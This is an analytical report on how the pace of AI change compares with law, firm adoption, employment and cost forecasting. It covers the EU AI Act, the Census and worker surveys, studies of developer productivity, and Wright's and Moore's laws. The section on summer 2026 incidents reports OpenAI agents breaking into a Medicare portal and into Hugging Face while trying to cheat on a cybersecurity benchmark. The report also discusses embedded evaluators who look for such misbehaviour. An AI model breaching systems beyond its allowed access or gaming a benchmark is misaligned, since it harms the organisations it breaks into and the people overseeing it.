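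Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and learns from employers' decisions. Employers mostly interview people near the top of the list, so the software gets little data on how well people near the bottom would have done. If it starts out underrating people who changed careers, little of what it learns from will correct the error. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of such feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects what it later learns from. Employers could help reduce the risk by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

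The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it alters the system's purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, much like changes under the FDA's plans. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists the main kinds of change, and the table applies some of them to the hiring software.

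| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Weekly retraining within limits documented in advance | No |
| The software begins to recommend dismissals | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| Unplanned retraining makes it less accurate for older applicants | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| The company upgrades a software library | Only if the upgrade was unplanned and affects compliance |

This is a sensible way to allow frequent updates, but a provider has a reason to describe its planned changes as broadly as possible. The exception will protect people only if assessors require narrow limits and a separate minimum score for each group at risk, since an overall score can hide a decline in one group.

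Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale. For the hiring software, some of that data will never exist, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

### Permitted changes that confuse users

A change to the software can be legal and beneficial and still mislead its users. Ferrario and Hatherley study what they call update opacity, which occurs when an expert user cannot tell why the current version gives a different answer than the previous version gave to the same input.

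The lung-scan software from the previous section illustrates the harm this can do. For every 10,000 patients, Version A flagged 186 of the 200 who had tumours and 1,176 of the 9,800 who did not, so about one flag in seven was real. Suppose a later version finds 91% of tumours and correctly clears 94% of healthy patients. It also meets the required minimums, but nearly one flag in four is real, and missed tumours rise from 14 to 18. A doctor who has learned over two years that most flags are false alarms should now take them more seriously and trust an all-clear slightly less.

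Sometimes the developer keeps no usable record of what changed. In other cases the record exists, but a doctor cannot find it or has no time to read it during a shift. Telling users about every update would not help either, because they would soon ignore the messages.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about changes the law already permits. For the scan software, the company might have to notify doctors whenever the share of real flags moved by more than five percentage points. Somebody would have to choose a threshold for each group of users, since a hospital's technicians need different information from its doctors.

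### Who decides that a general-purpose model has changed

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply, including developers of the most powerful models, which could pose risks to society as a whole.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how such rules apply to models that companies use internally, where updates can be especially frequent. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models assess risks throughout a model's life. They must update their report on the model when its capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more computing power for each answer. This duty applies when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has materially undermined the earlier case for the model's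 safety. The developer makes that judgement, and no outsider routinely checks it.

This is a weakness when updates are small, because their effects can add up even if no single change looks material. To see the total, the developer has to compare each version with the last fully assessed one, not with the previous day's. The code's wording seems to favour that comparison, because it refers to the earlier safety case, but a company could plausibly claim to have followed the code using either comparison.

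Laws in California and New York require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, but let each developer set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. A model retrained every five hours could change more than 430 times between two summaries. Regulators also do not receive the underlying test data to check the summaries against.

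### The law's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI's main model was then GPT-3, and ChatGPT did not exist.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | OpenAI's main model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its main terms | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models take effect | GPT-5, released five days later |
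| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties | GPT-5.6 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 between the proposal and the postponement, and GPT-6 about five weeks after the postponement. The original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The provisions on feedback loops and planned changes therefore remain untested.

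Counting model generations exaggerates how quickly a law goes out of date. Companies choose their own version numbers, and a ban on biased hiring software makes as much sense for GPT-6 as for GPT-3. Laws are most likely to go out of date when they depend on how developers build and release models, as a duty to test before release does.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later, and a hearing followed on 6 October.

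The response was much faster in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| The affected organisation knows | 10 September, after 84 days | By 16 July, within 5 days |
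| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | Date unknown | 20 July, after 9 days |
| Outside scrutiny | Hearing on 6 October, after 110 days | Independent report on 26 August, after 46 days |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. But a victim that does not notice a breach depends on the developer to find it and report it. The 84 days in the Australian case could include delays in finding the breach, in reporting it, or both.

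California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines can speed up reporting once a company knows about an incident, but they do not help it detect one. A breach of a government portal may fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

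In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim yet.

The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack are a useful guide to response times, because the same companies and governments would have to notice and report harm from a model that kept learning. Neither incident is known to have resulted from continual learning, and agents with frozen weights can break into systems too.

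### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who test only the finished model can miss problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development and that such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, a safety research organisation, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it does this kind of work, but the argument is sound, and it applies even more strongly to a model that never reaches a final version.

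In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms of METR's access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

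| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and approved employees |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

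Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Several researchers told NPR that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's arrangements also raise questions, because the company is paying its evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

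Of OpenAI's agreements, the one with METR is probably the most relevant to a changing model. METR will look for misbehaviour throughout OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints and training records as well as the finished model. At the end of November, OpenAI's programme consisted mostly of agreements and plans, and the main reports were still to come. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

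Even a well-run four-month assessment could easily end after a newer model has come out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and by early December Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

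Software that keeps learning fits only part of this description. The software can remain easy to change, as Cursor showed when it rewrote a reward and corrected Composer's behaviour. People's dependence on it is harder to undo, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. For AI, this would mean keeping old checkpoints, testing that they still work with the current product, and having a substitute ready.

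Critics of the pacing-problem argument reply that governments often do not need a new statute. Standards bodies and regulators can revise technical rules, courts can apply existing liability law to new products, and supervisors can investigate under powers they already have. The EU's Code of Practice appeared less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. By early October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the AI companies without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. American exchanges introduced their first new circuit breakers five weeks after the flash crash of 2010.

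Each of these routes can also be slow. Late standards helped delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. Anyone who sues over a faulty update has to show which version caused the harm, which may be impossible if the developer kept no logs. The European Commission already had the power to act against TikTok, yet it took 991 days to reach a preliminary finding on the app's "rabbit holes". Existing powers seem to work quickly mainly when the harm is easy to measure and the remedy is easy to specify, as with a sudden fall in share prices.

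Regulators could also rely less on judging individual models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends adding rules for whole companies, for the systems built on top of models, and for cloud providers. A company required to monitor its products and report incidents must keep doing so through every update. The paper also recommends keeping the rules for individual models, since much of a system's ability still comes from the model underneath.

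### The three times for laws and tests

OpenAI took about three months to update its leading model in late 2026, judging by the time from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unknown how often the agents in the two incidents had changed beforehand.

The effect lag is unknown too, because nobody has linked either incident to a particular update.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents, and California took about four months to sue. The response lag in the Medicare case was at least 84 days. Legislation has taken much longer. If the EU keeps to its new dates, the first high-risk duties will apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them.

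## How fast firms and jobs have changed with generative AI

A firm can buy generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, in an afternoon, but the purchase does not by itself change what the firm produces or whom it employs. Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff access to a chatbot, and some of them begin to use it, perhaps to draft letters. Later the firm may reorganise its work, for instance by letting software match invoices to payments while people check only the exceptions. Large changes in its output or hiring probably come only after that. Most surveys of "AI adoption" measure access or use, which have spread much faster than the later stages.

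### Access and use

Published rates of AI adoption in the United States differ widely, even for the same few weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses large language models | 54% |
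| Workers whose employer uses AI of any kind | 78% |

Allen treats the 78% as an upper limit on access. It far exceeds the 18% partly because most firms are tiny. If a town has 99 cafés with five workers each and one factory with 600, and only the factory uses AI, 1% of the town's firms use AI but 55% of its workers work for one that does.

Differences of this kind probably aren't the main reason for the gap, although Allen thinks they are. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey by employment for roughly the same months, the share rose only from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46-point difference between 32% and 78% must come mostly from who answers and how they understand the question. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may feel some pressure to report that their company uses AI.

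Wording has a large effect on the Census Bureau's series too. The Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and has changed its question twice.

| What firms had used in the past two weeks | Period | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to September 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% |
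| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | Since mid-October 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The jump in November 2025 is therefore weak evidence of growth. It was largest in manufacturing, where reported use rose by 159%, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in the office and not on the production line. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order forced the later change to "Super Intelligence". That change seems to have made little difference so far.

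The series with the second wording is the best guide to recent growth. It rose 7.3 points in under 11 months, according to figures in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over the last six surveys was 40.7%. From December to May, only firms with 20 or more employees increased their use significantly (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

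Surveys of workers give higher figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the summer of 2024 to 45.2% in the spring of 2026. But the same survey found that workers used AI for only 6.3% of their total working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of that total, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In a 40-hour week, that is about 53 minutes per worker, or two and a quarter hours for each person who used it that week, if those people account for all the savings. These are workers' own estimates, and workers don't necessarily use the time they save to do more work.

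### How much work firms have reorganised

No survey measures reorganisation directly, so the evidence for this stage is weaker. The Census working paper found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Probably few of them had reorganised their companies around a tool they used so little, though their staff may have used it more.

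Small firms that are keen on AI also tend to use it without fully integrating it into their core operations. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). People who join such a programme are not typical business owners, so the gap between use and full integration is more informative than either figure alone.

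*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links differences in AI use within and between countries to how firms manage their personnel and whether they encourage workers to use AI. Some obstacles are formal. Mowshowitz quotes the head of the freight company Flexport, who asked a large European logistics company how it was using AI and was told that it couldn't because of German works councils, elected bodies that have a say in workplace changes. The anecdote is secondhand, but updating a model would not remove such an obstacle.

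### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of reorganisation comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review, and merging adds them to the product.

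The average active developer at one company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company needed ten months to reach that level, although it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but rose as each developer adopted the tools and kept using them.

To separate AI's effect from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. With their estimates filled in, the more cautious version of their model is

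log y = α + δ + 0.11A + 0.025 log(1 + C)

Here y is the developer's number of pull requests that month, α is that developer's usual level, and δ covers whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month.

Starting to use AI multiplies output by e^0.11, or about 1.12. The rest of the gain comes from accumulated use (C), and each doubling of C raises output by only about 1.7%. At the amount of use the company had reached by April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, so the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplies output by e^0.38, or about 1.46. The raw figure of 2.09 is higher because it includes the general rise in output across the company.

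Accumulated use could matter because people learn to work with the tools. But productive developers also build up more AI-written lines, and three new Claude models came out during the study. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each release. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no model had come out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. So they could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of more practice. Other methods of estimating the effect of starting to use AI gave smaller results, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

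The company also had to change how it reviewed code. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would not show whether code is slowly becoming harder to maintain. AI use raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance.

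### Where the extra code goes

Code in a merged pull request still has to become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

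| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rises by 180%, but releases rise by only 30%. Most of the gap arises at steps where people have to make a decision, such as whether a change is good enough to merge or a product is ready to publish.

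Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. With equal shares for AI output A and human effort H, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, one step would produce

Q = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily code (A) and human effort (H) can replace each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, output (Q) is also 1. Doubling A raises Q to 1.21, and multiplying A by ten raises it to 1.26. Even with unlimited code, Q would stay at about 1.26. More human effort, or AI that also does the reviewing, would raise that limit.

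Counting releases could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, but they looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

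### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effects on employment have been small so far for most workers, as programmers' output would suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026.

The exception is workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service. Their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. This is a relative figure, so if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

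Economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). The timing partly supports this explanation. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other studies of young workers exposed to AI in the US and Britain date the start of the decline to 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March of that year, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November. But the gap kept growing after the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024, so interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation.

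In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative data on pay and working hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits and new tasks. Even so, the estimates rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs.

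The Danish study is better designed for this question because it can compare people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not, while the American study compares occupations, which may differ in other ways. But the American data extend more than three and a half years past ChatGPT's release, and the gap grew mostly in the later part of that period. Repeating the Danish comparison with 2026 records would show whether the effect was absent or only delayed.

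About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a slight rise in employment.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The best-known earlier case of this kind of delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery. Their share reached about half only around 1920, when manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly.

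David's explanation starts with factory layout. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine. Many early adopters of electricity simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. Larger gains came once each machine had its own small motor. A factory could then spread out over a single floor, with machines in the order the work required, and a fault no longer stopped the whole factory. Few owners would tear down a sound building to get these benefits, so much of the change came only when they built new ones.

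The software company's results are a little similar. Its gains were largest in new projects, and it had to rebuild its review process because output rose. But code is much easier to replace than a factory, so the forty years David describes are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. For example, a firm of 100 people might produce $10 million of services a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work and training colleagues, sales might fall to $9 million. Official statistics would count all 100 workers but not the new methods, and so record a 10% fall in productivity. If the redesign is worth the $1 million in lost sales, true output has not changed. If all 100 return to ordinary work the next year and produce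 $11.5 million, measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the improvement because part of the rise is a return on the uncounted investment.

They estimate that counting such investment connected with computers and software would have put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure.

The J-curve makes today's weak results hard to interpret. Nine in ten executives see no effect, which is what one would expect early in the curve, but also if AI never did much for most firms. Data on spending on training and new processes would help distinguish the two cases, because a firm that bought licences and changed nothing else has made no further investment that would produce gains later.

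### Whether slow diffusion will limit AI

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, even if models keep improving quickly. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can advance in months, but diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions change, and caution slows it further where mistakes are dangerous.

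People can use a new AI model such as GPT-5 on phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed wires and new factories. This is a good reason to expect rapid access and use, and both have been rapid. It gives less reason to expect speed in the later stages, which delay the effects on output.

A stronger reply is that software might do some of the reorganising itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI as capable as a human worker would spread very quickly, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and its copies could share what they learned. He thinks people blame slow diffusion for problems caused by AI's missing abilities. A new employee has to learn which customers always pay late and whom to ask about an odd contract. If an AI assistant learned these things as it worked, by keeping notes or updating its weights, each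 firm would have less to teach it.

The software company's experience gives this reply some support. Within months of human reviewers becoming the bottleneck, AI was reviewing more of the code than people were. But managers had to allow this, and nobody yet knows how much it will lower quality.

The disagreement depends on what slows firms down. If the obstacle is mostly a lack of knowledge about how each firm works, software that learns on the job could greatly shorten the delay. It would help much less if the obstacles are works councils, contracts or managers who won't give up their departments. Both probably matter, in proportions that differ by industry.

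### Evidence that learning software shortens adoption

None of the surveys and studies above measured whether firms' AI tools retained information from one month to the next. Faster adoption in 2027 would not be enough to show that such retention speeds up adoption, because the models will also be better and people will have more practice using them.

A direct test would give the same model to randomly chosen teams in one company. For half of the teams, the assistant would keep its notes or continue to train on their work, and for the rest it would start over each week. The company would measure how many months each group took to raise its output by 50%. It should count releases and customer use as well as pull requests, since producing code faster might only lengthen the review queue.

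Existing company records could offer weaker evidence. One study counted the AI-written lines of code each developer had accumulated. A similar study could also count how much work the assistant had done in each project. If a programmer moved to a project where the assistant had been used for a year and output rose quickly, that would suggest the software had learned something, because the programmer was new there.

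Older projects would be a particularly good test because they are full of unwritten rules, and AI did little for them at the software company. If learning assistants narrowed the gap between old and new code while frozen assistants with the same underlying model did not, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be somewhat weaker. If the learning assistants wrote better code but releases took as long as before, the argument would look stronger.

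### The three times for firms and jobs

The main models were updated every two to three months. New Claude models came out in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, while the software company was trying to double its output.

The effect lag at that company was ten months, from the announcement to the doubling of pull requests. If AI caused the gap among young American workers, the lag was at most two years and nine months, from ChatGPT's release to the first report of the gap in August 2025. In Denmark, AI had no measurable effect on pay or hours after two years.

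How long the response takes is unknown. The company moved much of its code review to AI within months of setting its target, but it did so in response to a backlog, and nobody has established whether this caused harm.

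## How well the pace of technological change can be forecast

One software company took ten months to double the number of code changes its programmers submitted, while American factories needed about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Neither case helps much in predicting how long the next change will take, so forecasters look for patterns that many technologies share. The most reliable patterns they have found are in product costs, which are easier to track than changes in firms or governments.

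### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate μ at −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar panels and −0.02 for American milk. These estimates mean that costs fell by about 39%, 10% and 2% a year.

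Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (total made so far)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the 1,000th aeroplane costs $100,000, the 2,000th will cost $80,000 and the 4,000th $64,000. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied his rule to products whose designs kept changing.

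Under Wright's law, a company or government can make a technology's cost fall sooner by producing it faster, but under Moore's law the rate of production has no effect on the cost.

### Six rules tested on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, the researchers fitted each rule to the data available up to then and compared its forecasts with what happened later, a method called hindcasting.

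Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. A rule with more adjustable numbers can overfit, meaning it matches chance patterns in the old data that will not recur.

The two laws perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew by a fairly steady percentage each year. Suppose cumulative production grows by 40% a year and cost falls by 10% a year. Production then doubles about every two years, and cost falls by about 20% with each doubling. The data fit both laws equally well, and only a sharp change in the growth of production could show which is more accurate. Forecast errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

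Tests of this kind make Wright's law look slightly more accurate than it would be in practice. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the law on 51 products and assumed that the forecaster knew future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

Data from the Second World War can help show whether higher production lowers prices or lower prices raise production, because governments bought weapons to fight the war, not because weapons had become cheap. Our World in Data's *learning curve* describes a study of wartime prices by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, and concludes that production experience drove prices down. But Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, say that a steady exponential trend predicted the same prices about as well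 as Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production. Making more of something probably lowers its cost, but researchers still dispute how much of the usual decline this explains.

### The expected size of a forecast error

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

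Each year, y changes by a constant μ plus a random surprise n_t with standard deviation σ. The effect of each surprise lasts, so if a shortage pushes the cost up by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher level.

The forecaster does not know μ, so she averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue for τ more years. Her forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

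- Each of the next τ years brings a new surprise with variance σ², which adds up to σ²τ.
- Her estimate of the trend is an average of m noisy changes, so it has variance σ²/m. She multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m.

The expected squared error is therefore

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose σ is 0.2 and she uses five past changes to forecast five years ahead. The expected squared error is 0.04 × (5 + 5) = 0.40, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.63. Since y is a logarithm, an error of this size means the true cost is higher or lower than the forecast by a factor of e^0.63, or about 1.9. If she forecasts a cost of $100, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true cost will be between $53 and $188. If the cost has been falling by 10% a year, she would forecast a fall of 41% over the five years, but there is about a one-in-five chance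 that the product will cost more than it does today.

| Years ahead | Error factor with 5 past changes | Error factor with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These figures apply if she knows σ. If she has to estimate σ from the same five changes, the expected squared error doubles, and the factor at five years rises from 1.9 to about 2.4.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each using only five past changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but were larger than it predicts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

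The choice of technologies probably made the results look better. The researchers started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole history, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

Solar panel prices have since made it possible to test the method on new data. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and a fall of about 10% a year would have brought that to $0.30 by 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $0.26 for that year. The comparison is rough because the two figures are in dollars of different years, but the forecast was good. More elaborate methods have not clearly done better. Of about 570 scenarios from 13 models used in climate policy, 85% assumed higher solar costs than Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast, mostly because the models started from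 outdated prices.

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have noisier costs. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit gives a σ of about 0.4 for a technology with a μ of −0.5. For such a technology, a five-year forecast based on five past changes would be a twelvefold fall in cost, with an error factor of 3.5 in either direction.

### Surprises that last more than a year

The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as independent noise would produce. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that one year's surprise partly carries over into the next:

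y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

Here v_t is the new surprise in year t, and θ is the share of it that recurs the following year. With θ at 0.63, a shortage that adds 0.10 to the logarithm of cost this year adds another 0.063 next year.

This correlation makes forecasts worse in two ways. Five past changes contain less independent information about the trend, because a run of good years may come from one lucky event. Future surprises also add up faster, since each is likely to be followed by another in the same direction. In the example above, the standard error rises from 0.63 to 0.81, and an error of 0.81 corresponds to a factor of about 2.2.

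Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matches the observed errors. Direct estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25. These estimates are unreliable because most series are short, but the higher value may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in μ.

### When the trend itself changes

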